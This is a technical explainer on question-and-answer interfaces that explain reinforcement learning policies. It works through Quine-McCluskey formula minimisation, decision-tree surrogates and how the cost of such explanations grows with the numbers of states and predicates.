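# Explaining reinforcement learning agents by question and answer when states and actions are many, and selecting the state features that matter

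## Reinforcement learning agents and the questions people ask them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have applied it to robots, video games, stock trading and the choice of drug treatments. Training usually produces a large table of numbers or a neural network, which people who work alongside the machine cannot interpret. A query-based explanation interface takes a question about the agent's behaviour, such as "When do you inspect a part?", and computes an answer from the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

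Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built an interface that several later interfaces use as a model or baseline. They applied it to several kinds of robot controller, including one for a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt. Six yes/no conditions describe that robot's situation, and it has four actions, so a reader can reason about it by hand.

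### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

A state is everything the agent takes into account about its situation at one moment. Suppose the inspection robot's state includes the position of the nearest part on the belt, the angles of the arm's joints and whether the camera has already photographed the part. Each of these variables is a state feature. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as inspecting the part or waiting. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number the designers chose so that good behaviour adds up to a high total. The policy maps every state to an action or, in some agents, to a probability for each action.

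An agent that chased only the next reward would do badly at most tasks, so training aims at the total over time, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected total G if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

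Suppose the robot earns 10 for inspecting a part, loses 1 for every step it waits, and finishes after inspecting one part, with γ at 0.9. If a part is within reach, inspecting it now has a Q-value of 10. If the robot waits one step and then inspects the part, which is still within reach, the Q-value of waiting is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value will therefore inspect now. The gap of 2 is the discounted reward lost by waiting, and it would be far larger if the belt were about to carry the part away.

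Some training methods learn Q-values and derive the policy from them, while others produce a network that outputs the action directly. The training method affects which explanation tools an interface can use, because some tools require Q-values and others require only the agent's choices.

### Why an answer in words needs predicates

An answer to the question about inspection might be accurate but useless to a co-worker if it used raw features, such as "the robot inspects when the belt coordinate is between 0.41 and 0.78 and the second joint is above 1.2 radians". A predicate is a yes/no test on a state, and the test can be put in words, such as "the part is within reach". The test may be a short piece of code that compares the distance from the arm to the part with the arm's length. One predicate can draw on several features, and several predicates can draw on the same feature.

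Predicates help people ask questions as well as understand the answers. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes a method that translates states into concepts a person can recognise, so that the question and the explanation use the same vocabulary. If a system accepts only joint angles, a person can't ask it what the robot does with a part within its reach.

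Once a developer has chosen the predicates, each state reduces to a list of true or false values, one per predicate. Each distinct list is an abstract state, which represents all the states that share it. Six predicates allow at most 2⁶ = 64 abstract states. The reduction loses information. Suppose the robot inspects a part 20 centimetres away but waits when the part is 60 centimetres away, and "within reach" is true at both distances. If the other five predicates also have the same values in both cases, no answer built from the six can distinguish when the robot inspects from when it waits, so the developer has to add a predicate.

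Some agents do not need a separate vocabulary of this kind. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) presented PolicyExplainer, a visual interface for people who do not know reinforcement learning. One of their agents recommends drugs for HIV patients. Six features describe its states: counts of infected and uninfected cells of two types, the amount of free virus, and the strength of the immune response. An HIV researcher already knows what these mean, so PolicyExplainer answers questions with ranges of their values. Each range is a yes/no test, and the interface finds the cut-off points from the policy, not from a developer. Mishra and colleagues assume that a domain expert can understand the features. They therefore left out video games whose states are images, since a pixel has no such meaning.

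### Four types of question

Most query-based interfaces accept a small set of question templates. The inspection robot shows how they differ.

| Question | Example, with an invented answer | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| When | "When do you inspect a part?" "When a part is within reach and I have not yet inspected it." | The whole policy |
| Why | "Why did you inspect that part?" "It was within reach and I had not yet inspected it." | One decision |
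| Why not | "Why didn't you inspect that part?" "It was not within reach. I inspect parts that are within reach." | One decision, set against an alternative |
| What | "What do you do when no part is within reach?" "I wait." | The policy in every state that meets a condition |

The alternative action in a "why not" question is called the foil. People often state only half of the comparison. Someone who asks "Why didn't you inspect that part?" names the foil, inspecting, and assumes that both sides know what the robot did instead. "Why" and "why not" questions both concern a single decision, but to answer "why not", the interface usually has to find at least one other state in which the agent does take the foil and report what differs.

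The set of questions varies between systems. PolicyExplainer supports "why", "why not" and "when". *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the work of Hayes and Shah to teams of agents and uses "when", "why not" and "what". Each question template has a slot for the agents concerned. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses the same three questions for teams whose members act on separate policies.

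All these interfaces answer with conditions, which are facts about the state. An interface can also answer with consequences, for example that the robot inspected the part because waiting would have let the belt carry it away. *Contrastive Explanations* does this, on the view that a non-expert mostly wants to know what the agent expects to result from its behaviour and whether that is good or bad. That view is plausible for someone judging whether a choice was wise, but less so for someone who works next to the robot and needs to know when the arm will move.

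A condition that accurately describes when an agent acts also may not be what causes the action. Suppose a signal lamp lights up whenever a part comes within reach. "I inspect when the lamp is on" would then describe the robot correctly in every state it meets, even if the lamp had no influence on the policy. Anyone who took the lamp to be the cause would discover the mistake only when somebody changed the lamp.

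### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

Hayes and Shah were concerned with people and robots that work together, who need to know what to expect of each other but rarely have a common language for communicating it. Reading the robot's control code may not help, especially if statistical methods produced the policy. The human co-worker wants answers that help predict what the robot will do, and researchers can test this directly. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, participants read explanations and then answered 12 prediction questions of the types "when", "why not" and "what". For all three types, they got significantly more right than with a baseline method. The baseline described each agent's behaviour without the context of the other agents, so the result is stronger evidence for including that context than for using question and answer.

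An engineer looking for a fault starts from odd behaviour, as in Mishra and colleagues' example of a robot that can carry two boxes but fetches them one at a time. Their imagined user finds a state in which the robot stands at a second box with room to carry it but moves east, and asks why it did not pick up the box. The answer is that the robot moves east when it already holds a box and picks one up when it holds none. This might apply only in part of the grid, so the user asks "When do you pick up a box?" and learns that the robot does so only when it is empty-handed. Offering both questions is useful because the user can come to suspect a fault by asking "why not" about one decision, then confirm it across the whole policy by asking "when".

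A clinician checking a recommendation is considering one patient and one proposed drug combination, and wants to know whether another combination would have been better. Three researchers in HIV and vaccinology, none of whom knew reinforcement learning, spent several weeks with PolicyExplainer. Two of them said the questions helped them think through other options, and one singled out the "why not" questions. This evidence is limited to three people's comments, and the safety of such a system would depend on whether its answers let a doctor catch a bad recommendation, which Mishra and colleagues did not test.

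The three users can tolerate different mistakes. A co-worker can accept an answer that omits a rare exception if the exception is harmless. For the engineer, a rare exception may be the fault they are looking for. The clinician needs the answer to be correct for the current patient, even if it is wrong for others.

### Where these interfaces sit among explanation methods

Researchers usually separate local explanations, which account for one choice of action, from global ones, which describe the policy as a whole. Query-based interfaces offer both, so they are hard to classify. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts methods by what they explain and how. It counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain an action and 13 that explain a sequence of actions. The survey has no class for methods that answer questions, and lists Hayes and Shah's work among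 eight that group states into describable clusters and PolicyExplainer among five visual toolkits.

That placement is based on how each system works internally, and it hides how much the two have in common. It also separates methods that address the same question. A reader who wants to answer "why not?" has to look under methods that construct a similar state in which the agent would have taken the foil, methods that compare the expected outcomes of two actions, and methods that play out an alternative sequence. Of the 238 works that Saulières places squarely in the field, only 55 include a user study, so for most of these methods nobody has reported whether a person could use the result.

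One of two related alternatives to query-based interfaces is to make the policy readable from the start, for instance by training a small decision tree instead of a neural network. If such a policy performs well enough, a person can read many answers directly from it. Query-based interfaces are for policies that already exist and that nobody wants to retrain.

Policy summaries, the second family, show a person a few selected clips of the agent at work but don't let the person ask questions. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared one such method, HIGHLIGHTS, with ASQ-IT, an interface where people use predicates to describe the behaviour they want to see. Participants had to work out what triggered a certain behaviour. After two videos, four of the five people with the fixed clips guessed the trigger, compared with two of the eight who used ASQ-IT. But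 the ASQ-IT users who had found the right trigger could then verify it, while one participant complained that even a hundred videos would not help "because I need to refute". With 13 people, the study only weakly suggests that asking questions helps more with checking a guess than with forming one.

Recent systems use a language model to interpret questions, so people no longer have to follow a template. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 read free-form questions about an agent that controls the pumps of a four-tank water system and chose an explanation tool for each. It chose correctly 96.7% of the time. The tools explain only single decisions, and the paper leaves explanations of the whole policy to future work, so the system cannot answer "When do you raise the pump voltage?" A newer language model might understand the question better, but someone would still have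 to supply a tool that computes the answer.

### The problem of scale

Computing that answer is easy for the inspection robot, because an interface can go through all 64 combinations of its predicates. It quickly gets harder as the number of states, features and actions grows. Mishra and colleagues wrote that PolicyExplainer has "limited state and action scalability". Their HIV agent has continuous features and so no finite list of states, so they extracted the 568 most important states it had encountered and explained those. Answers also get longer. When Mishra and colleagues ran the text method of Hayes and Shah on a taxi that moves about a grid of 25 cells, several of their ten student participants gave up on the explanations as too wordy, though a rival team, not Hayes and Shah, had adapted the method for the comparison. For large state spaces, Mishra and colleagues propose extracting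 or clustering the important states and compressing the description of each state into fewer dimensions. Selecting the state features that matter is a related remedy. It leaves fewer conditions to combine and read, but it does not reduce the number of actions to compare, and it may drop a feature that a rare but important decision depends on.

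## How an interface computes an answer

A good answer to "When do you inspect a part?" is true of every state in which the robot inspects a part and false of every other state. Hayes and Shah's system searches for the shortest logical formula that separates these two groups of states. Mishra and colleagues train a decision tree to copy the policy, and their system, PolicyExplainer, takes its answers from the tree's branches. Both can be exact on a small problem with every state recorded, but they go wrong in different ways when some states are missing.

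### From a question to two lists of states

Hayes and Shah's system starts from a log of the state and the robot's action at each step. The log has the same form whether the controller is a neural network, a table of Q-values or a set of hand-written if-then rules, so the same system can explain all of them.

The system then matches the question to a template, such as "When do you …?", with a slot for one of the robot's actions. More recent systems use language models for this step. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B turn a free-form question into a database query that selects the relevant rows of the log. A separate program computes the answer from those rows, and a fixed template puts it into words. The researchers also had three smaller language models write the answer directly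 from the selected rows, but the models dropped some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest. A stronger model might do better, but a template can't accidentally leave out a condition.

For a "when" question, the target states are those in which the robot took the action being asked about, and all other logged states are non-targets. The system evaluates every predicate in every state, which turns each state into a string of ones and zeros. In a simplified example, the inspection robot has three predicates: the feed is on (F), the camera has detected a part (D), and a part is within reach (R). Its log contains four abstract states.

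| F, D, R | Situation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | The feed is off and there is no part | Wait |
| 100 | The feed is on but no part has arrived | Wait |
| 110 | A part is coming but is out of reach | Wait |
| 111 | A part is within reach | Inspect |

A log of ten thousand steps could be reduced to these four rows. The rows don't record how often each situation occurred, so a situation the robot met once has the same weight as one it met thousands of times.

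### Minimising the formula by hand

The table already contains one correct answer, which is that the robot inspects when the feed is on, a part is detected and a part is within reach. With six predicates and a dozen target states, an answer like this would fill a page. Hayes and Shah shorten such answers with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which finds the shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not" that is true of the target states and false of the others.

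The algorithm comes from electronics. Willard Quine published the basic method in 1952, and Edward McCluskey extended it in *Minimization of Boolean Functions* (1956), a paper on designing switching circuits for computers and telephone exchanges. A circuit designer lists every combination of inputs and the output each should produce. The designer may leave some outputs unspecified, and the algorithm can then assign whichever outputs make the formula shorter.

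Four of the eight possible combinations never appear in the robot's log: 001, 010, 011 and 101. Hayes and Shah's pseudocode seems to let the algorithm either cover or exclude such combinations, as a circuit designer would. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* supports that reading, since its version of the procedure gives the algorithm one list of combinations to cover and another to exclude, and leaves the rest unspecified.

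The algorithm begins by merging. If two combinations differ in a single digit, that digit makes no difference between them, and an x can replace it. The target and the free combinations all take part:

- 001 and 011 give 0x1
- 001 and 101 give x01
- 010 and 011 give 01x
- 011 and 111 give x11
- 101 and 111 give 1x1

Patterns that have an x in the same place can merge again. Merging 0x1 with 1x1 gives xx1, as does merging x01 with x11. Nothing merges with 01x. The two remaining patterns are xx1, which means "a part is within reach", and 01x, which means "the feed is off and a part is detected".

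The algorithm then picks the fewest patterns that cover all the targets. The only target is 111, and only xx1 covers it, so the formula is R. The interface puts the phrase for R into its sentence template and prints "I inspect when a part is within reach."

Suppose somebody switches off the feed while a part is in front of the arm, and the robot waits. This adds a fifth row to the log, 011, as a non-target. The only merges still possible are 001 with 101, which gives x01, and 101 with 111, which gives 1x1. These two do not merge with each other, and 010 merges with nothing. The target 111 fits only 1x1, so the answer becomes "F and R", or "I inspect when the feed is on and a part is within reach." The new row changes the answer even though the policy is the same.

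Choosing among patterns takes more work when there are several targets. With the same five rows, "When do you wait?" has four targets (000, 100, 110 and 011) and one non-target, 111. Merging leaves three patterns.

| Pattern | Meaning | 000 | 100 | 110 | 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0xx | The feed is off | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| x0x | No part is detected | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xx0 | No part is within reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

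Only xx0 covers 110, and only 0xx covers 011, so the answer must include both. Together they also cover 000 and 100, which makes x0x unnecessary. The answer has two clauses: "I wait when the feed is off or when no part is within reach." A person can do this on paper for three predicates, but the work grows exponentially with the number of predicates.

### Overstatement and understatement

Terra and colleagues point out that people who read a condition next to an action may assume that the agent takes the action whenever the condition holds, and also that it does so only then. An answer overstates if its condition holds in a state where the agent does not take the action, and understates if the agent takes the action in a state where the condition does not hold.

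"I inspect when a part is within reach" also covers 001, where a part is within reach but the camera has missed it. If the robot would wait there, the answer is too broad, and no one could tell from the log. The system could instead treat every unseen combination as a non-target. Then 111 would have nothing to merge with, and the answer for the original four-row log would be "when the feed is on, a part is detected and a part is within reach". This answer is longer, and it would be too narrow if the robot also inspected parts with the feed off.

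An overstatement leaves someone working beside the arm waiting for a movement that never comes. An understatement is more dangerous because the arm moves when they expect it to stay still, so the short answer isn't necessarily the worse one here.

Leaving combinations free made sense for circuits because a designer often knows that a certain combination of inputs will never occur. For a robot, a combination missing from the log may just be rare and could still occur. People also tend to ask about unusual situations. An interface could list the unseen combinations that its answer covers, or put the agent into those states in a simulator and observe what it does. With three predicates, either would take little work.

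Gaps in the log can also produce ties. If row 110 is deleted, the log no longer shows a part that is detected but out of reach. "I inspect when a part is detected" and "I inspect when a part is within reach" are then equally short and equally correct, and the choice between them depends on details of the software. The question "When do you wait?" also has two tied answers, "when no part is detected" and "when no part is within reach". If the system picks "detected" for inspecting and "not within reach" for waiting, the two answers contradict each other in the deleted state, where both conditions hold.

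When Terra and colleagues ran Hayes and Shah's method on LunarLander, a standard exercise in which the agent lands a small spacecraft, an average of 1.9 conditions appeared under more than one action. They attributed this overlap to the algorithm minimising the formula for each action separately.

### How "why not" and "what" questions differ

According to Mishra and colleagues, Hayes and Shah's method answers "Why didn't you inspect that part?" by comparing states in which the robot inspects with similar states in which it takes the action it chose instead. The answer can then include what was different and when the robot does inspect.

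*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* produces the comparison with the minimiser by changing its lists of target and non-target states. The target is the state the person asks about, and the non-targets are the states in which the foil did happen. In the inspection example, suppose the robot is in 110 and somebody asks why it isn't inspecting. The target is 110, the only non-target is 111, and the shortest formula that separates them is "not R", meaning that the robot isn't inspecting because no part is within reach.

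That works because the two states differ in only one predicate. State 100 differs from 111 in two, "no part is detected" and "no part is within reach", and the minimiser can return either one alone as a complete answer. Someone told only that no part was detected may expect the robot to inspect as soon as the camera detects one, but the robot will wait until the part is also within reach. The extra sentence about when the robot does inspect is therefore worth including.

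To answer "What do you do when no part is within reach?", the system searches in the opposite direction, from states to actions. The person supplies the condition, so the system translates their words into predicate values, finds the states that match and reports the actions the agent takes there. In the four-row log, three states match and the robot waits in all of them. If the actions differed, the system would have to list them, ideally with the conditions for each. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, people instead use "what" questions to ask what the agents do after they complete a task, and the answer lists the tasks that follow.

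*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) notes that answers to all these questions cover only the agent's immediate behaviour, not its goals. "I wait when no part is within reach" might describe a robot that is saving power or one about to inspect. PolicyExplainer goes a little further by showing the subgoal the agent is pursuing in a given state, such as picking up a passenger, where it can identify one.

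### Three case studies and a later test

Hayes and Shah demonstrated their system on a delivery robot in a four-by-four grid, on CartPole, and on the inspection robot. CartPole is a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. Together, the demonstrations covered hand-written logic, a table learned by reinforcement learning, and a deep neural network.

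For CartPole, the paper compares the computed answer with an expert's. This comparison can show whether an answer is sensible, but not whether a co-worker would predict the robot's behavior better after reading it. The paper had no user study, so the case studies are mainly evidence that the method runs on different controllers.

Terra and colleagues ran the method again on CartPole with much simpler predicates, and it gave no answer. They used one threshold for each state feature, making each one either low or high. CartPole has four features (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed), which makes 16 abstract states. Over about 10,000 logged steps, all 16 combinations appeared among the states in which the agent took an action. A formula true of every combination contains no conditions, so there was nothing to print. The same thing happened on MountainCar, where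 an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

The pole example shows why this happens. If the pole leans slightly to the right and is swinging quickly back to the left, the agent may need to push left to catch it. If it leans far to the right and is swinging back slowly, the agent may need to push right. Both states have a "high" angle and a "low" turning speed, so they share an abstract state even though the actions are opposite.

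The failure is therefore due more to those predicates than to the minimiser. A developer who knew the task could write a predicate that combines angle and speed, such as "the pole will fall to the right unless the cart moves", and the minimiser could use it. But writing such a predicate requires already understanding the policy fairly well, and an interface is supposed to help people who don't.

On LunarLander, the method's answers averaged 56.9 clauses. When Terra and colleagues turned the clauses into rules for choosing actions, the rules agreed with the agent 42.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four actions. The method did better in a simulation of mobile-phone antennas, where the agent tilts each antenna up or down or leaves it alone. Its answers there averaged 16.8 clauses, and the rules agreed with the agent 72.0% of the time.

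The replacement that Terra and colleagues propose groups similar states, keeps the combinations of predicate values that occur most often in each group, and reports only the predicates that have the same value throughout those combinations, instead of computing an exact formula. In a sample answer about when to tilt an antenna upwards, each clause has a percentage, such as 19.31% for the first. On LunarLander, the new method needed only 24.4 clauses, but its 41.4% agreement was slightly worse than the original method's. It did give an answer for CartPole, with 73.2% agreement.

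Their other experiments show that the results depend heavily on the thresholds. Setting each threshold at the feature's median is simple, but it can separate many similar states. They also trained a small decision tree on each feature to find values at which the agent's actions change. Using these values instead of medians raised agreement for their own method from 68.3% to 81.8% on MountainCar and from 33.8% to 49.0% on LunarLander. Using five levels per feature instead of two raised average agreement over all four environments from 74.7% to 80.2%, but lengthened the answers from 14.8 to 20.3 clauses.

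Even with better thresholds, some abstract states will contain more than one action, so a developer has to decide which of them count as targets for a given action. Including every state where the agent sometimes takes the action will overstate where it does so, while including only those where it always does will understate it. A majority rule makes some mistakes of both kinds. Terra and colleagues compared four ways of weighting the rules, and weighting by how often the agent takes each action when a condition holds worked best. It agreed with the agent 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for weighting by the share of an action's recorded uses that the condition covers.

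### Taking rules from a decision tree

The ranges of feature values in PolicyExplainer's answers come from a decision tree. Mishra and colleagues start with a table that lists each state's feature values and the action the policy takes there. They train the tree to predict the action from the features. The tree is a surrogate model, a simpler model that copies the policy in a form people can read.

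Each branching point in the tree compares one feature of the state with a threshold. The state goes left if the feature's value is below the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds an action. The path from the root to that leaf is a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, then take this action".

A path can test the same feature several times, so PolicyExplainer simplifies the rule. It starts with each feature's full range of possible values and narrows that range each time the path tests the feature. Suppose a path for the inspection robot requires the part to be closer than 80 centimetres, the belt to be slower than 0.2 metres per second, and the part to be closer than 40 centimetres. The resulting rule has two conditions, "closer than 40 centimetres" and "slower than 0.2 metres per second", because the third test makes the first redundant. The length of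 a rule depends on the number of different features on the path, which may be far smaller than the number of tests.

To answer a "why" question, PolicyExplainer follows the path for the given state and displays the path's rule as a line through the relevant features, with a range marked on each. In one example from the HIV agent, the explanation for giving no drugs uses four of the six features.

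For a "why not" question, PolicyExplainer searches for the nearest state in which the policy takes the action the user asked about, and shows that state's rule alongside the rule for the actual decision. The user has to compare the two. For example, when a user asks why the HIV agent recommended no drugs instead of a protease inhibitor alone, the two rules share one feature and differ in the others.

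"Nearest" means the smallest Euclidean distance between the two lists of feature values, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. This distance depends on the units. If two patients differ by 1,000 in a cell count and by 5 in immune response, the cell count accounts for almost the whole distance, even if the difference in immune response matters more medically. Rescaling the features helps, but someone has to choose the scale. Categories are a bigger problem. If the taxi's four possible destinations have the codes 0 to 3, destination 0 counts as closer to 1 than to 3 only because of the numbering.

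For a "when" question, PolicyExplainer finds all the leaves that hold the action, counts the states in each, and displays the rules for the three largest. This limits the answer to three rules, but it can leave out some of the states where the agent takes the action. Hayes and Shah's method tries to describe all of those states, however long the answer becomes. In PolicyExplainer, a pie chart shows how many states each explanation covers, and hovering over it highlights those states on a map of the whole policy, so people can see which ones the explanation leaves out.

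Mishra and colleagues want these three rules to represent the most frequent cases, but their method counts states rather than visits. A leaf with 50 states that the agent almost never enters would rank above one with 10 states that it enters all the time. An interface with access to a log could count visits instead, which would suit a co-worker better. An engineer looking for a rare fault might want the smallest leaves.

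On the five-row inspection log, a tree can reach the same result as the minimiser. It splits first on R, because the robot always waits when no part is within reach, and then splits the remaining states on F. The path to the "inspect" leaf gives the rule "F and R". The unseen states 001 and 101 also follow these branches, so the tree, like the minimiser, gives answers for states that nobody recorded. Because every state ends in exactly one leaf with one action, two rules from the same tree cannot conflict, whereas two separately minimised formulas can assign different actions to the same state.

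### Overfitting on purpose

Mishra and colleagues deliberately overfitted their trees, letting them follow the training data very closely. Practitioners usually avoid this because an overfitted model does badly on new data, but Mishra and colleagues reasoned that, with access to the entire state space and the policy, they didn't need to hold back any data for testing. Fidelity, the share of states in which the tree's action matches the policy's, was at least 99% in all three of their domains.

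The reasoning is sound for the taxi. The grid has 25 cells, the passenger is at one of four locations or in the taxi, and there are four possible destinations, so the list has at most 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. If a tree memorises all of them, there are no new states on which it could do badly. The interface can also easily find the remaining errors of up to 1% by comparing the tree with the policy in every state, and then warn people about them.

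Nobody can list all of the HIV agent's states, so a fidelity of 99% means only that the tree matches the policy in almost all of the 568 states that Mishra and colleagues selected. A new patient's blood values will almost certainly match none of those states, and the fidelity figure doesn't guarantee that the tree matches the policy in other states.

A tree can have perfect fidelity on the list and still put a threshold in the wrong place. Suppose the inspection robot inspects parts at 20 centimetres and waits when they are at 60, and the list contains no distances between the two. Tree-building software commonly puts the threshold halfway, at 40, but the policy might switch at 25 or at 55. If it switches at 25, the rule "I inspect parts closer than 40 centimetres" wrongly includes parts between 25 and 40. If it switches at 55, the rule leaves out parts between 40 and 55 that the robot does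 inspect.

Deliberate overfitting makes this worse, because the tree keeps splitting until it fits nearly every oddity in the list. Some leaves may then rest on one or two states, with thresholds that would change if the sample were slightly different. A developer who cannot list all the states has to take the usual precaution of training the tree on some states, measuring fidelity on others, and stopping the tree's growth once fidelity on the held-out states no longer improves. Even then, the measured fidelity applies only to states like those in the sample. The 568 HIV states were selected by importance, so testing on some of them would reveal little about the patients left out.

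## What grows when states, features and actions multiply

Before writing any code, a developer can work out much of the computation and reading that a query-based interface will require. The interface has to visit states, combine predicates and compare actions, and a person has to read the clauses it produces. The numbers of states, predicate combinations, action comparisons and clauses grow at different rates, so a design can handle one easily and still fail because another is too large.

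### States to visit

An agent with n yes/no features can be in up to 2ⁿ states. Ten features give 1,024 states, 20 give about a million, and 30 give about a billion. If an interface needs a millisecond per state to look up the agent's action and evaluate the predicates, going through every state would take about one second with 10 features, 17 minutes with 20 and 12 days with 30. A computer twice as fast could handle only one more feature in the same time.

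The number of possible states grows faster when features have more than two values. The box-carrying robot of Mishra and colleagues moves about a four-by-four grid with two boxes. The robot and each box can be in any of 16 cells, and the robot has room for 0, 1 or 2 more boxes, which gives up to 16 × 16 × 16 × 3 = 12,288 combinations. A third box would raise this to 196,608, and an eight-by-eight grid with two boxes would raise it to 786,432. The rule that the robot picks up a box only when it is empty-handed would take the same few words in every case, so a large number of states doesn't by itself mean a long answer.

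When features are continuous, the number of possible states depends on how many levels a developer divides each feature into. Ten levels for each of the HIV agent's six features would give a million combinations, and the 568 states that Mishra and colleagues selected could cover at most 0.06% of them.

Agents usually reach only a small fraction of the possible states. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that a trained policy produced only 63 abstract states in a search-and-rescue task, where three robots with six predicates each allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144. An interface that works from a log might therefore have to handle dozens of rows rather than hundreds of thousands.

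The log still has to be long enough to include rare situations. If a situation has probability p at each step, and the steps are independent, a log of N steps misses it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. A log of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of missing a situation that arises once in 10,000 steps, and tripling the log's length reduces that chance to 5%. For a fault that arises once in a million steps, the same 5% risk requires a log of three million steps. In practice, consecutive steps resemble each other, so the log has to be even longer.

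### Predicates to combine

Hayes and Shah warn that the time and memory needed by the Quine-McCluskey algorithm grow exponentially with the number of predicates. Each position in a pattern can hold 0, 1 or x, so n predicates allow 3ⁿ patterns. The patterns that remain after merging, such as xx1 and 01x in the four-row inspection example, are called prime implicants.

For a team of robots, n is the number of robots times the number of predicates per robot. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives 3ⁿ/ln n as an upper bound on how the computation grows. Three robots with six predicates each have n = 18, and the expression comes to about 1.3 × 10⁸. Adding a fourth robot raises n to 24 and the result to about 9 × 10¹⁰, more than 600 times as much.

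The expression closely resembles known limits on the number of prime implicants. Chandra and Markowsky (1978) proved an upper limit in *On the Number of Prime Implicants* and showed that some functions come close to it. Citing their results, Talebanfard (2014) puts the maximum between the order of 3ⁿ/n and the order of 3ⁿ/√n in *On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs*. Since √n is always larger than ln n, 3ⁿ/ln n is a safe but slightly loose bound. The exact maximum is still unknown for large n. According to Chukhrov's *Properties of Boolean functions with the extremal number of prime implicants*, the known limits differ by a factor of the order of √n, which is about four for 18 predicates.

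The exact maximum number of prime implicants is known for very small problems. Sloane's *Maximal number of prime implicants of a Boolean function of n variables*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists 1, 2, 6, 13, 32 and 92 for one to six predicates. A question about the inspection robot, which has six predicates, therefore never produces more than 92 prime implicants, whereas 3⁶/ln 6 is about 407.

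Talebanfard describes the function behind the lower limit, which amounts to a rule that is true when at least a third and at most two thirds of the predicates hold. Each prime implicant requires one third of the predicates to be true and another third to be false, and leaves the rest open. There are n!/((n/3)!)³ ways to divide n predicates like this. For six predicates that gives 90, two short of the maximum.

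| Predicates (n) | Abstract states (2ⁿ) | Prime implicants of the one-third to two-thirds rule | 3ⁿ/ln n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 90 | 407 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 34,650 | 214,000 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 17 million | 134 million |
| 24 | 17 million | 9.5 billion | 89 billion |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 5.6 trillion | 61 trillion |

These figures don't measure running time. The algorithm also builds patterns that it later merges into others, and it still has to choose among those that remain. In the search-and-rescue experiments, the baseline version answered a "when" question with three robots in 72.4 milliseconds, far too quickly for a laptop to have built a hundred million patterns. With four robots, it failed to finish within an hour, although multiplying 72.4 milliseconds by the growth in the bound would have predicted about 48 seconds. The expression is therefore useful for ruling out designs that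 cannot work, but developers have to measure the running time.

The number of predicates can also grow unintentionally. CartPole has four features, so one threshold per feature gives four predicates. If a developer uses five levels per feature, with a predicate for each level such as "the pole leans slightly left", there are 20 predicates and about 3.5 billion possible patterns. Only 5⁴ = 625 combinations of levels can occur, because a pole can't lean slightly left and far right at the same time.

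### When the structure of a policy keeps the numbers down

The worst-case rule in the table would be an unusual one for an agent to follow. Talebanfard notes that a formula with k clauses has at most 2ᵏ − 1 prime implicants, regardless of the number of predicates. So if four clauses describe a set of states exactly, the algorithm will find at most 15 prime implicants for that set.

The set includes the targets and every combination that the algorithm is free to cover. In the example with three rescue robots, 63 states are logged, which leaves 262,081 combinations free. Even if the targets alone have a short description, that doesn't limit the number of prime implicants in the much larger set. A short log therefore doesn't reduce the computation that the textbook version of the algorithm needs, and may increase it.

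Talebanfard's own result covers sets of states that can be defined by listing pairs of conditions that must not hold together. For example, a robot might inspect unless the feed is off and the guard is open, or the lamp is out and the belt is moving. With n predicates, such a set has at most 3^(n/3) + 2^(n/2) prime implicants. For 18 predicates that is 1,241, compared with 17 million for the rule in the table. Policies built from simple prohibitions are therefore much easier to handle than the general bound suggests, provided the log or a simulator covers most of the combinations.

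### Why finding the shortest formula is hard

After finding the prime implicants, we still have to choose the fewest that together cover all the targets. Suppose three sensors, A, B and C, check the same part for faults, and a robot calls a human whenever they disagree. Six of the eight combinations of readings are targets, all except 000 and 111. There are six prime implicants, each requiring one particular sensor to report a fault and another to report none.

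Three prime implicants are enough to answer "When do you call a human?": "When A reports a fault and B does not, or B does and C does not, or C does and A does not." Swapping the two letters in each condition gives another correct answer of the same length. A person can find both by trial and error. With 90 prime implicants, there are 2⁹⁰ possible selections. A good algorithm can skip most of them, but no known algorithm is fast in every case.

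This difficulty remains even if the interface has a complete table of the right output for every combination. *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, by Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, gives a new proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a table has a formula with at most k clauses. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. "Quickly" here is relative to the length of the table, which doubles with every predicate. The problem is at least as hard in the worst case for a log with gaps, since a complete table is a log without gaps.

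The problem gets harder if the input is a formula instead of a table, as when a developer wants to shorten a long set of hand-written control rules. Even checking a proposed answer may take a long time, because the short formula must agree with the long one on every combination. According to *The complexity of formula minimization*, Christopher Umans proved in 1998 that this version is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe includes problems harder than any in NP.

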